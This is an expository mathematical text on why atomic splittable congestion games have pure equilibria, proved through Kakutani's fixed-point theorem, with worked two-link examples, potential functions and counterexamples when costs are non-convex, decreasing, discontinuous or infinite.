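### Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem concerns functions, which give one value at each point, but a player may have many best replies to the same strategies of the others. For example, if two links cost 1 per unit at every load, every division of her weight between them costs the same. Best replies therefore form a *set-valued map*, which assigns to each point x of S a set φ(x) of points of S. A fixed point of such a map is a point x that belongs to its own set φ(x).

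Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to these maps in 1941. Suppose again that S is nonempty, compact and convex. A set-valued map φ from S to itself has a fixed point if

- φ(x) is nonempty for every x;
- φ(x) is convex for every x;
- φ has a *closed graph*: if xⁿ converges to x, yⁿ converges to y, and each yⁿ belongs to φ(xⁿ), then y belongs to φ(x).

A map on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why the values must be convex. Let φ(x) contain only 1 when x is below 1/2, only 0 when x is above 1/2, and both 0 and 1 when x is exactly 1/2. Its graph is one horizontal piece along the top of the unit square and another along the bottom. The graph is closed but never meets the diagonal, so φ has no fixed point. At x = 1/2 the set {0, 1} is not convex because it lacks the numbers in between. Adding them gives a vertical segment that joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at (1/2, 1/2).

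The closed graph matters for a similar reason. If φ(x) is {3/4} for x < 1/2 and {1/4} for x ≥ 1/2, every value is a single point and therefore convex, but the graph again jumps over the diagonal. The graph is not closed, because points on its upper piece converge to (1/2, 3/4), which is not on the graph.

Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by approximation. Suppose first that S is a simplex. We divide it into many tiny simplices, choose one point of φ(v) for each of their corners v, and interpolate linearly inside each tiny simplex. This gives a continuous function from S to itself, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The fixed point is a weighted average of the points chosen for the corners of one tiny simplex.

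We repeat the construction with ever finer divisions. Since S is compact, we can choose a subsequence along which the fixed points converge to a point x and the chosen values and their weights also converge. The corners converge to x too, because the simplices shrink. Since φ has a closed graph, each limiting value belongs to φ(x). The point x is a weighted average of these values, so it also belongs to φ(x), which is convex. If S is not a simplex, we can enclose it in a large simplex T and assign to each point of T the set that φ assigns to the nearest point of S. This new map has the same properties, and any fixed point of it lies in S, where it agrees with φ.

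### The best-reply map

For the splittable game, S is the joint strategy space K, the product of the players' strategy polytopes. For each profile x, let Bᵢ(x) be the set of player i's strategies yᵢ that minimise her private cost Cᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ). The *best-reply map* B sends x to the set of profiles y in which every yᵢ belongs to Bᵢ(x). Each player replies to the others' strategies in x, not to their new strategies in y.

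A profile x belongs to B(x) exactly when each xᵢ minimises player i's private cost against x₋ᵢ. This is the definition of a pure equilibrium, so the fixed points of B are exactly the pure equilibria. We now check the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, assuming that every unit cost is finite, nondecreasing and convex at all nonnegative loads.

**The domain.** Each strategy polytope is nonempty, compact and convex, and so is the product K.

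**Continuity.** The next steps use the continuity of the private costs, which the assumptions already imply. A finite convex function on the loads from 0 upwards can be discontinuous only at 0, the end of its domain. For x between 0 and 1, monotonicity and convexity give

c(0) ≤ c(x) ≤ (1 − x) · c(0) + x · c(1).

The right-hand side tends to c(0) as x tends to 0, so c(x) does too. This step requires monotonicity. For example, a cost that is 1 at load 0 and 0 at every positive load is convex but discontinuous at 0. Since each unit cost is continuous, each private cost is a continuous function of the whole profile.

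**Nonempty values.** A continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its minimum, so every player has at least one best reply.

**Convex values.** Because a player's private cost is convex in her own strategy, any average of two best replies is also a best reply. The calculation with second derivatives in the previous section assumed a smooth unit cost, but a cost with kinks works as well. Let q be the player's own amount on a resource and r the others' load. Her cost there is

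q · [c(q + r) − c(r)] + q · c(r).

The second term is linear in q. In the first, both factors are nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex in q, and a product of two such factors is convex. To check this, let the factors be f₀ and g₀ at one point and f₁ and g₁ at another. At the mixture with weights 1 − t and t, their product is at most

[(1 − t)f₀ + tf₁] · [(1 − t)g₀ + tg₁] = (1 − t)f₀g₀ + tf₁g₁ − t(1 − t)(f₁ − f₀)(g₁ − g₀).

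The two differences in the last term never have opposite signs, so the product never exceeds the average (1 − t)f₀g₀ + tf₁g₁. Each Bᵢ(x) is therefore convex, and so is their product B(x).

**Closed graph.** Suppose that the profiles xⁿ converge to x, the profiles yⁿ converge to y, and each yⁿ belongs to B(xⁿ). Take any player i and any strategy zᵢ open to her. Since yᵢⁿ is a best reply to the others' strategies in xⁿ,

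Cᵢ(yᵢⁿ, x₋ᵢⁿ) ≤ Cᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢⁿ) for every n.

As n grows, both sides converge by continuity, and an inequality of this kind survives in the limit:

Cᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

The strategy zᵢ was arbitrary, so yᵢ is a best reply to x₋ᵢ. The same holds for every player, so y belongs to B(x).

Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile x that belongs to B(x). Every atomic splittable congestion game with finite, nondecreasing, convex unit costs therefore has a pure equilibrium.

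The proof requires the strategy sets only to be compact and convex, so it also covers the polymatroid base polytopes. It allows players to have different unit costs on the same resource. It also works if we replace the convexity of c with the weaker condition from the previous section, that c is nondecreasing and x · c(x) is convex, provided that c is continuous.

### Links with a capacity

The queueing delay 1/(C − x) becomes infinite when the load x reaches the capacity C. On parallel links whose total capacity exceeds the players' combined weight, a small change to the costs solves this problem. The altered cost on each link equals the true delay up to a load of C − ε and follows the tangent at that point for higher loads. The altered costs are finite, increasing and convex, so the altered game has an equilibrium.

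If ε is small enough, every load in this equilibrium is below C − ε. Suppose instead that some link carried at least C − ε. At least one of the n players would have at least 1/n of the load on that link. Her marginal cost there would be at least her own amount times the slope 1/ε², which grows without bound as ε shrinks. The links' total spare capacity is fixed, so at least one link has a substantial share of it, and her marginal cost on that link stays below a bound that does not depend on ε. For small ε, she would therefore gain by moving some traffic there, which contradicts equilibrium.

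At loads below C − ε, the altered delays equal the true ones. At higher loads, the tangent lies below the true curve, so a deviation that does not benefit a player under the altered delays does not benefit them under the true ones either. The profile is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game.

Orda and colleagues instead apply the fixed-point argument directly to costs that can be infinite. They assume that some player can always escape an infinite cost, so no equilibrium has an overloaded link.

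### The two-link example solved

In the example from the previous section, player 1 has weight 1, player 2 has weight 2, and the unit costs are x on link a and x + 1 on link b. The best replies are

a₁ = (5 − 2a₂)/4, capped at 1, and a₂ = (3 − a₁)/2.

The joint strategy space is the rectangle of pairs (a₁, a₂) with 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 2. Player 2's best replies form a straight line from (0, 3/2) to (1, 1). Player 1's best replies follow the side a₁ = 1 until a₂ reaches 1/2, then a straight line to (1/4, 2). Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the two graphs meet.

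Substituting the second formula into the first gives a₁ = (2 + a₁)/4, so the two formulas meet at a₁ = 2/3 and a₂ = 7/6. The cap does not bind because 2/3 is below 1. The load is 11/6 on link a and 7/6 on link b.

| | Link a | Link b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's amount | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 2's amount | 7/6 | 5/6 |
| Unit cost | 11/6 | 13/6 |
| Player 1's marginal cost | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| Player 2's marginal cost | 3 | 3 |

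Each marginal cost is the unit cost plus the player's own amount. Player 1's marginal costs are 11/6 + 2/3 on link a and 13/6 + 1/3 on link b, and both equal 5/2. Player 2's are 11/6 + 7/6 on link a and 13/6 + 5/6 on link b, and both equal 3. Neither player can lower her cost by moving weight, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The unit costs of the two links still differ by 1/3. Neither player moves weight to link a, which has the lower unit cost, because each already has 1/3 of a unit more there than on link b, so extra congestion on link a would raise her cost more than extra congestion on link b.

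In the previous section, each player started with one unit on link a, which gave player 1 a cost of 2 and player 2 a cost of 4. At the equilibrium their costs are 35/18 and 71/18, so each is lower by 1/18. If the players take turns making best replies from that starting point, player 1's amount on link a goes from 1 to 3/4 to 11/16, and its distance from the equilibrium value of 2/3 shrinks by a factor of four each time. Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't guarantee this convergence in general or give another way to reach an equilibrium.

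### When one best reply is enough

In the two-link example each player has exactly one best reply, so B is an ordinary function and Brouwer's theorem is enough. The same is true whenever all unit costs are convex and strictly increasing, because each player then has only one optimal load vector.

Brouwer's theorem also requires the best reply to vary continuously, which follows from the closed graph. Suppose xⁿ converges to x but the best replies to xⁿ do not converge to the best reply to x. Then some subsequence of these replies stays at least some fixed distance away from the best reply to x. By compactness, a further subsequence converges to a different profile, and by the closed graph that profile is also a best reply to x, which contradicts the uniqueness of the best reply.

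With constant costs, we have to work with sets of best replies rather than single ones. Such sets also arise when costs are constant only at low loads. Suppose that two operators have weight 1 each and share two links, on which the unit cost is 1 up to a load of 1.5 and rises linearly above that. If the second operator puts r on the first link, the first operator can keep the unit cost at 1 on both links by putting any amount q on the first link such that q + r lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Neither link ever costs less than 1 per unit, so these amounts are exactly her best replies. They form the interval from 0.5 to 1 for r = 0, from 0 to 1 for r = 0.5, and from 0 to 0.5 for r = 1.

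A player can also have many best replies if we describe a strategy by its division, meaning the amount placed on each allowable set, rather than by its loads. At the junction with roads a or b followed by c or d, a player whose only best reply in loads is half a unit on each road has a segment of best replies in divisions. Kakutani's theorem applies to this description too, because the divisions form a simplex and loads depend linearly on the division, which makes the private cost convex in it.

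If unit costs are differentiable, we can use Brouwer's theorem even when best replies are not unique. Let μ(x) be the list of all players' marginal costs on all resources at the profile x, and let g(x) be the point of K nearest to x − μ(x). This function moves each player's weight away from resources with a high marginal cost and then returns to the nearest feasible profile. It is continuous because a differentiable convex function has a continuous derivative and the nearest point of a convex set varies continuously. By Brouwer's theorem, some profile satisfies g(x) = x.

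Such a profile is an equilibrium, because a point x of a convex set is the nearest one to x − μ(x) exactly when −μ(x) makes no acute angle with the direction from x to any other point of the set. This condition is the variational inequality that characterises equilibrium. The best-reply argument has the advantage of needing no derivatives.

### The history of the argument

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. He says that one profile *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. To show that one exists, he notes that the set of profiles countering a given profile is convex and that the graph of the countering relation is closed, then applies the theorem. In a footnote, he thanks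 David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem to simplify the proof. In his 1951 paper, Nash used Brouwer's theorem instead.

In Nash's setting, each set of best replies is convex because expected payoffs are linear. In matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to match should always show heads if the other player's probability of heads is above 1/2, and always tails if it is below. At exactly 1/2, every mixture is equally good, so a vertical segment fills the jump in the graph of her best replies, as in the picture above. Without mixed strategies, the segment would be missing. A splittable player gets the intermediate points by dividing her weight, and her sets of best replies are convex because her cost is convex.

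Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952) extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. When a player has infinitely many pure strategies, the probability distributions over them lie in such a space. Glicksberg deduced that a game has a mixed equilibrium if each player's pure strategies form a compact set and the payoffs are continuous. This covers splittable games with any continuous unit costs, convex or not, but the equilibrium may require players to randomise over ways of dividing their weight.

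For pure equilibria of splittable games, researchers usually cite the theorem in Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). Rosen's players maximise payoffs that are concave in their own strategies, which is equivalent to minimising convex costs. The strategies available to one player can depend on what the others choose, so the theorem covers hard limits on shared links. In the earlier example of such a limit, the set of joint strategies is a square with a missing corner, which is convex even though it is not a product.

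The proof above covers such cases if a joint reply replaces the players' separate replies. Let φ(x) be the set of profiles y in the joint space that minimise the sum of Cᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) over all players. The same reasoning shows that φ has a fixed point x, and this x is an equilibrium. If one player could lower her cost by a move that respects the limit, the profile after her move would belong to the joint space and give a smaller sum, but x already minimises the sum. Without shared limits, φ is the best-reply map, because each term of the sum depends on a different player's new strategy.

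Orda and colleagues observed in 1993 that their routing game is equivalent to one of Rosen's games, but they still outlined the proof by Kakutani's theorem because their definitions differ slightly from his. They allow more general costs than the product of amount and unit cost. A user's cost on a link may be any continuous function of all users' amounts there, as long as it is convex in her own amount. Their existence argument takes one paragraph, and most of their paper concerns uniqueness, for which Rosen's conditions generally fail in their game. Cominetti and colleagues cite Rosen for existence, and Harks covers it in one sentence.

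### A direct proof for affine costs

When all players have the same affine unit cost αx + β on each resource, with α and β nonnegative, there is a proof without fixed points. Cominetti and colleagues define a single function of the profile whose minimum is an equilibrium. Write X for the load on a resource and xᵢ for player i's amount there. Their function is

Φ = Σ [(α/2) · (X² + Σᵢ xᵢ²) + βX],

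where the outer sum runs over all resources, each with its own α and β.

To see how it works, take one resource and let r be the load of everyone except player i. Her cost there is xᵢ · (α(xᵢ + r) + β) = αxᵢ² + αrxᵢ + βxᵢ. In Φ, the terms for this resource that involve xᵢ are

(α/2) · ((xᵢ + r)² + xᵢ²) + βxᵢ = αxᵢ² + αrxᵢ + βxᵢ + (α/2)r².

The two expressions differ only by (α/2)r², which player i cannot change. So when only one player changes her strategy, Φ changes by exactly as much as her private cost. A function with this property is an *exact potential*. Rosenthal's existence proof for players with one indivisible unit also uses a potential.

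Since Φ is continuous and K is compact, Φ has a minimum. No player can lower her private cost there by changing only her own strategy, because that would lower Φ by the same amount, so the minimum is a pure equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium minimises Φ, because Φ is convex and the first-order conditions for its minimum are the equilibrium conditions. Φ is convex because it is a sum of squares and linear terms with nonnegative coefficients, and the conditions coincide because the derivative of Φ with respect to xᵢ is αX + αxᵢ + β, which is player i's marginal cost.

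In the two-link example, Φ is 5 when each player has one unit on link a. When player 1 moves a quarter of a unit to link b, her cost falls from 2 to 1.875 and Φ falls from 5 to 4.875. When player 2 then moves an eighth of a unit onto link a, her cost and Φ both fall by 1/32. The minimum of Φ is 29/6, or about 4.833, at the equilibrium (2/3, 7/6).

The potential also limits how inefficient an equilibrium can be. The players' total cost is the sum of αX² + βX over resources. With K players, the sum of the squares xᵢ² on each resource lies between X²/K and X², so Φ lies between (K + 1)/(2K) times the total cost and the total cost itself. The equilibrium minimizes Φ, so its total cost is at most 2K/(K + 1) times the lowest possible total. For two players this factor is 4/3. Cominetti and colleagues use a different method to improve the bound to (3K + 1)/(2K + 2), which is 7/6 for two players.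 In the example, the total cost is 5.889 at the equilibrium, and the lowest possible total is 5.875.

### Why the direct proof does not extend

For curved unit costs, a potential of this kind does not exist in general. If Φ is an exact potential, its derivative with respect to each player's amount equals that player's marginal cost. Since the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation, the effect of player j's amount on player i's marginal cost must equal the effect of player i's amount on player j's. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives this test for games in which each strategy is a single number, where it is both necessary and sufficient. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, derive it for strategies with several coordinates, such as load vectors.

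On one resource, player i's marginal cost is c(X) + xᵢ · c′(X). Its derivative with respect to xⱼ is

c′(X) + xᵢ · c″(X),

while the derivative of player j's marginal cost with respect to xᵢ is

c′(X) + xⱼ · c″(X).

The difference is (xᵢ − xⱼ) · c″(X). For affine costs c″ is 0, so the two effects are equal. With a curved cost they differ whenever the players have different amounts on the resource, because the player with more traffic there is more sensitive to a change in the slope.

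Two players with weight 1 each give a concrete example of the failure. The first link has unit cost x², and the second has a constant unit cost of 1. The players start with all their weight on the second link and take turns moving until they return to where they started.

| Move | Her cost before | Her cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 puts her whole unit on the first link | 1 | 1 | 0 |
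| Player 2 puts half of hers on the first link | 1 | 13/8 | +5/8 |
| Player 1 moves back to the second link | 9/4 | 1 | −5/4 |
| Player 2 moves back to the second link | 5/8 | 1 | +3/8 |

An exact potential would change by 0, +5/8, −5/4 and +3/8 in these steps, a total of −1/4. But the final profile is the same as the first, so the total change would have to be zero. Therefore no exact potential exists, even though each unit cost is convex and nondecreasing and the game has a pure equilibrium by Kakutani's theorem. Harks likewise notes that games with quadratic costs do not in general have a potential.

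Affine costs that differ between players can also fail the test. If player i's unit cost on a resource has slope αᵢ, the two effects are αᵢ and αⱼ, so the players must have the same slope on that resource to pass. Their constants may differ, because replacing βX by the sum of βᵢxᵢ in Φ again gives an exact potential.

Identical players are a special case in which minimisation still works for curved costs. Cominetti and colleagues use a potential function to describe the equilibrium when all players have the same origin, destination and weight. If K such players use the same strategy, each has X/K on a resource with load X, and her marginal cost is c(X) + (X/K) · c′(X). This is the derivative of

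(1/K) · X · c(X) + (1 − 1/K) · ∫₀ˣ c(t) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to the load X. Each term is convex in X. Minimising the sum of these expressions over all loads the players can jointly produce, and giving every player an equal share of each load, yields a pure equilibrium. This function is not an exact potential, since it does not track a player's cost when she alone departs from the common strategy. Players with unequal weights cannot all use the same strategy, and for them the existence proof with general convex costs relies on a fixed-point theorem.

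## What happens when an assumption of the proof is dropped

If players cannot divide their weights, the strategy sets are no longer convex and an equilibrium may not exist. Even when players can divide their weights freely, an equilibrium may not exist, depending on the shape of the cost functions.

### A cost that levels off

Two players share link a, whose unit cost equals its load up to a load of 1 and stays at 1 for higher loads. Player 1 has weight 2 and can also use a private link with a constant unit cost of 1.1. Player 2 has weight 1 and can also use a private link with a constant unit cost of 0.9. Let x and r be the amounts of weight that players 1 and 2 put on link a.

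The unit cost min(load, 1) is continuous and nondecreasing but not convex, because its slope drops from 1 to 0 at a load of 1. It also violates the weaker condition that Harks uses, because the slope of load times unit cost drops from 2 to 1 at that load.

Player 1 pays

- x · (x + r) + 1.1 · (2 − x) if x + r ≤ 1;
- x + 1.1 · (2 − x) = 2.2 − 0.1x if x + r ≥ 1.

She can keep the load low by choosing x = (1.1 − r)/2, at a cost of 2.2 − (1.1 − r)²/4, or she can accept the maximum price. At the maximum price, each unit on link a saves her 0.1, so she should send both units there, at a cost of 2. The smaller amount has the lower cost when (1.1 − r)² > 0.8, that is, when r is below 1.1 − √0.8 ≈ 0.206. Above that value, she sends both units on link a.

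At r ≈ 0.206 she has two best replies, 0.447 and 2, each with a cost of 2. Their midpoint, 1.224, has a cost of 2.078, so her set of best replies is not convex. Convexity is the only condition of Kakutani's theorem that fails.

Player 2 never wants to push link a to its maximum price, because 1 is more than the 0.9 she pays on her private link. Her best reply is

r = max(0, (0.9 − x)/2).

No pair of strategies is a best reply for both players, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If player 1 sends everything, player 2 stays off link a, but player 1 can then lower its cost to 1.8975 by sending 0.55 units. If player 1 sends (1.1 − r)/2, the two formulas give x ≈ 0.433 and r ≈ 0.233. Player 1's cost is then about 2.012, and sending everything would lower it to 2.

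If the players take turns making best replies, their choices cycle. Suppose player 1 puts everything on link a and player 2 withdraws from it. Player 1 then cuts her amount on link a to 0.55, player 2 returns with 0.175, player 1 cuts to 0.4625, and player 2 increases to about 0.219. Because this is above 0.206, player 1 puts everything on link a again.

The nonexistence of a pure equilibrium does not depend on the flat part of the cost. Wolitzky (2024), in *Fundamental Solution Concepts*, gives a theorem that when payoffs vary continuously, a limit of pure equilibria is a pure equilibrium of the limit game. If unit costs arbitrarily close to min(load, 1) gave games with pure equilibria, some of those equilibria would converge to a pure equilibrium of this game, which has none. So smooth, strictly increasing costs close enough to min(load, 1) also give games with no pure equilibrium.

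The same problem arises in markets. If a player with weight w has a private link at unit cost b and sends x units over link a at unit cost c, her total cost is bw − x · (b − c). She therefore maximises x · (b − c), like a firm that sells x units at a price that falls as total sales rise. Harks and Klimm (2015), in *Equilibria in a class of aggregative location games*, reproduce a 1985 example by Novshek that has almost the same numbers. Two firms produce at unit costs of about 0.95 and 1.10. The price falls one for one with total output up to 0.99, then stays almost flat until output passes 5. The only candidate for an equilibrium has outputs of about 0.40 and 0.25. At these outputs, the firm with the lower unit cost earns 0.159 but could earn 0.238 by producing about 5 units.

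### The mixed equilibrium

The toll game still has a mixed equilibrium by Glicksberg's theorem, which requires continuous costs but not convex ones. Randomising makes the set of best responses convex, as it does in matching pennies, because if 0.447 and 2 are both optimal, every lottery between them is too.

For player 1 to randomise between these amounts, player 2 must put r ≈ 0.206 on link a. Suppose that player 1 chooses 0.447 with probability p and 2 otherwise. Player 2's expected marginal cost on link a must then equal the 0.9 on her private link:

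p · (0.447 + 2r) + (1 − p) · 1 = 0.9.

With r ≈ 0.206, this gives p ≈ 0.706. Player 2 has no better reply than r ≈ 0.206, where her expected cost is about 0.870. Her expected cost is convex for r up to 0.553, and any larger r pushes link a to its maximum price whatever player 1 does, which brings her total cost above 0.9. Player 2 therefore doesn't randomise.

The load on link a is about 0.65 with probability 0.706 and about 2.21 with probability 0.294. When it is 2.21, player 2 would have been better off not using link a.

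### Non-convex costs with an equilibrium

The conditions of the existence theorem are sufficient but not necessary. The toll game has a pure equilibrium for many other weights of player 1. Sending everything saves her 0.1 per unit compared with using only her private link, so she saves less this way when her weight is smaller. If her weight is 1.5, sending everything saves only 0.15, which is less than the roughly 0.188 she saves at x ≈ 0.433 and r ≈ 0.233. This pair is therefore an equilibrium, even though her private cost is still not convex.

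If player 1 has weight 4, she saves 0.4 by sending everything, more than the 0.3025 she could save by sending only part of her weight when player 2 stays off the link. It is therefore also an equilibrium for her to send everything and for player 2 to stay off the link. A pure equilibrium fails to exist only when player 1's weight is between about 1.88 and 3.025.

A 1981 theorem by Nishimura and Friedman explains the lower limit. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) presents it as follows: an equilibrium exists, even without convex costs, if costs are continuous and, at every profile that is not an equilibrium, some player's best replies all lie on the same side of her current strategy in some coordinate. At a weight of 2, this second condition fails at x ≈ 0.489 and r ≈ 0.206. Player 2 is already playing a best reply there, while player 1's best replies, 0.447 and 2, lie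 on opposite sides of 0.489. At a weight of 1.5, player 1 is indifferent between 0.387 and 1.5 when r ≈ 0.325, and player 2 chooses that amount when x ≈ 0.249. Both of player 1's best replies are larger than this x, so the condition holds.

Kakutani's argument also works under a weaker condition than convexity. Wolitzky states the theorem for payoffs that are *quasi-concave* in a player's own strategy, so her cost never rises and then falls along any line through her strategy set. Player 2's cost in the toll game has this property, because it may fall at first but keeps rising once it starts to rise. Player 1's cost lacks it, because it falls, rises until the load reaches 1, and then falls again.

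Quasi-convexity is hard to check in a congestion game because, unlike convexity, it isn't always preserved when functions are added. A player's total cost may not be quasi-convex even if their cost on each resource is.

### A cost that falls before it rises

The unit cost must be nondecreasing as well as convex. A game with two identical links is a counterexample when only convexity holds. The unit cost of each link is the larger of 4 − 2 · load and load − 2, which is 2 at a load of 1, 0 at a load of 2 and 1 at a load of 3. A bus line might behave like this if buses run more often as ridership grows but eventually become crowded.

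Player 1 has weight 1 and player 2 has weight 2. Player 2 can always reduce her cost to 0 by putting both units on the link that player 1 is not using. Player 1 prefers to share a link with player 2, because her cost is then 1, whereas alone on a link it is 2.

Dividing her weight doesn't help player 1. As she moves weight onto one link, her cost rises while that link's load is below 1, is concave between 1 and 2, and falls above 2, so it is always lowest when her whole unit is on a single link. Player 2's only best reply is to put everything on the other link, and player 1 then wants to switch to that link too. The game is a version of matching pennies and has no pure equilibrium. Harks and Klimm use the same conflict, between a player who wants to share resources and one who wants to avoid sharing, in an example with fixed quantities.

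The proof fails at the same step as in the toll game. If the unit cost falls as traffic increases, a player who adds traffic lowers the cost of her earlier units, and this can make her private cost concave even though the unit cost is convex.

### Costs that jump

A finite, nondecreasing, convex unit cost cannot jump. However, *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) notes that transport economists use costs with jumps to model traffic lights and tolls that change in steps.

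A jump in a cost function can leave even a single player without a best reply. Suppose that she has weight 2, that link a costs 1 per unit at loads below 1 and 3 per unit at loads of 1 or more, and that another link always costs 2 per unit. If she puts x on link a, her total cost is 4 − x for x below 1 and 4 + x otherwise. This cost approaches 3 as x rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so she can improve on every division. Her cost is quasi-convex in x, so the discontinuity alone causes the problem. Randomising doesn't help, because her expected cost would still be above 3.

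If the lower unit cost still applies at a load of exactly 1, she puts 1 unit on link a and her cost is 3. The unit cost is then *lower semicontinuous*, meaning that its value at a jump is no higher than its limit from either side. A lower semicontinuous cost has a minimum on any compact set.

The cost at a load of exactly 1 also matters with two players. Let each have weight 1 and a private link with cost 2, and let link a have cost 1 below a load of 1 and cost 3 above it. If the lower cost applies at a load of exactly 1, every profile with a total of 1 on link a is an equilibrium, because adding traffic would raise the cost on link a to 3 and any traffic moved off it would face a cost of 2 instead of 1. If the higher cost applies, no pure equilibrium exists. At loads below 1, a player with some weight on her private link would move a little more onto link a, and at loads of 1 or more, anyone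 on link a would leave.

The proof also uses continuity to show that the best-reply map has a closed graph. Reny describes a 1958 game by Sion with quasi-concave but discontinuous payoffs, in which every player always has a best reply but no pure equilibrium exists. Players 1 and 2 each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 wins if she picks 0 and player 2 picks at most 1/2, or if she picks 1 and player 2 picks more than 1/2. Whatever one player does, the other has a winning reply. Player 1's best reply jumps from 0 to 1 as player 2's number passes 1/2.

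Some games with discontinuous payoffs still have a Nash equilibrium. Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, proved that weaker conditions can replace continuity when strategy sets are compact and convex and payoffs are quasi-concave. In one easily checked version, each player must be able to secure almost her current payoff even if the others change their strategies slightly, and if one player's payoff drops suddenly in the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles, another player's must rise.

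When the lower price applies at the threshold, the two-player game meets both conditions. A player can move a little traffic to her private link so that a small increase in the other player's traffic doesn't trigger the higher price. The unit cost is lower semicontinuous, so no player's cost jumps up in the limit.

### Costs that become infinite

The queueing delay 1/(C − load) becomes infinite at the capacity C, yet Orda and colleagues apply Kakutani's theorem to it directly.

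A player's queueing cost isn't continuous everywhere, even if infinity counts as a value. If the others put 1 − 2δ on a link of capacity 1 and the player adds δ, her cost there is δ/δ = 1, however small δ is. In the limit, the others fill the link exactly and she puts nothing on it, so her cost there is 0. The closed-graph argument still works because it requires only that her cost at a limit not exceed the limit of her costs, and that the cost of any fixed strategy vary continuously with the others' loads. Both conditions hold for queueing delays.

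Kakutani's theorem still gives an equilibrium, but it may be useless. Suppose two players, each with weight 1.5, share two links, each with capacity 1. Neither player can achieve a finite cost, so neither can improve, and every profile is technically an equilibrium.

Orda and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some player can always escape an infinite cost by rerouting alone. On parallel links, this holds whenever total capacity exceeds total weight, because the links' capacities minus the other players' loads then add up to more than the player's own weight. Leaving out links that the others have filled cannot reduce this sum, so her traffic fits on the remaining links.

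On other networks, players may be unable to avoid infinite costs by changing strategy alone, even when capacity is sufficient. Let links s, t and u each have capacity 1.5, and let both players have weight 1. Player 1 can use t alone or s and u together. Player 2 can use u alone or s and t together. If both use their pairs, s carries 2 units and both costs are infinite. If player 1 moves an amount p to t, the load is 2 − p on s and 1 + p on t. These loads cannot both be below 1.5, so player 1 cannot make her cost finite by moving alone. By symmetry, neither can player 2.

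Neither player can escape infinite cost on her own, but if both switched to their single links, t and u would each carry 1 unit at a cost of 2 per unit. The game also has an equilibrium with finite costs, in which each player puts about 0.69 on her single link and 0.31 on her pair. The assumption of Orda and colleagues rules out games with such infinite-cost equilibria.

The assumptions also exclude "abrupt" limits, where the cost is finite up to capacity and infinite beyond it. An equilibrium may still exist, but comparing marginal costs no longer identifies it. In the two-player game with the lower price at the threshold, let the higher price be infinite instead of 3. Each player putting half a unit on link a is still an equilibrium. Each player's marginal cost is then 1 on link a and 2 on her private link, although she uses both. The difference is the value of an extra unit of capacity,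 which the usual conditions leave out.

Such limits are common in practice. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, list parking spaces, charging ports and runway capacity as examples. In their model, which has a continuum of users instead of a few large players, anyone who uses an overloaded resource receives a payoff of minus infinity. So that everyone has a feasible choice, they give each group of users at least one option without a capacity limit, such as not travelling.

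## Splitting a weight, randomising, and being many small users

A pair of fractions such as (1/2, 1/2) can describe a player who splits her weight evenly between two links, a player who tosses a coin to choose one link for her whole weight, or a crowd of small users, half of whom take each link. The possible fractions form the same simplex in each case, but the costs and equilibria differ.

### Splitting and tossing a coin

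Suppose a player with weight 1 is the only user of two links, each with unit cost c(x) = x. If she sends half a unit along each link, her cost is 1/2 per unit and 1/2 in total. If she tosses a coin and sends the whole unit along one link, her cost is 1 whichever way the coin lands. The coin toss doubles her cost, even though the average amount on each link is half a unit in both cases.

The unit cost is linear, but her private cost is quadratic, because sending an amount q over a link costs her q · q = q². The expected value of q² is the square of the expected amount plus the variance. The coin toss puts 0 or 1 on each link with equal probability, so the variance is 1/4 per link and the two links together add 1/2 to her expected cost. She incurs this extra cost because the coin toss puts all of her traffic on the same link, while splitting puts only half on each.

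If a second player puts half a unit on each link, the curvature of the unit cost matters as well.

| Unit cost | Player 1 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | splits evenly | 1 | 1 |
| x | tosses a coin | 3/2 | 1 |
| x² | splits evenly | 1 | 1 |
| x² | tosses a coin | 9/4 | 5/4 |

The coin toss changes the loads from 1 and 1 to 3/2 and 1/2. With the linear cost, player 2's total cost stays the same because the increase on the busier link equals the decrease on the other. With the cost x², the unit costs become 9/4 and 1/4, which average 5/4 instead of 1, so her total cost rises. Player 1's cost is 5/4 higher than if she had split. Of this increase, 1/4 comes from the higher average unit cost and 1 from her own traffic always being on the busier link.

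A splittable player therefore has no reason to randomise when unit costs are convex and strictly increasing. Her expected cost is then strictly convex in her own loads, even if the other players randomise, so only one load vector is optimal. Every mixed equilibrium of such a game is pure. Player 1 in the toll game could randomise in equilibrium only because her private cost was not convex.

An unsplittable player can randomise between links but can't split its weight across them, which would give a lower expected cost. For example, two unsplittable players of weight 1 are in a mixed equilibrium if each tosses a fair coin to choose between two links with unit cost x, where x is the link's load. Each player's cost is 1 if they choose different links and 2 if they choose the same one, so the expected cost is 3/2. Two splittable players who each put half their weight on each link would each have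 a cost of 1.

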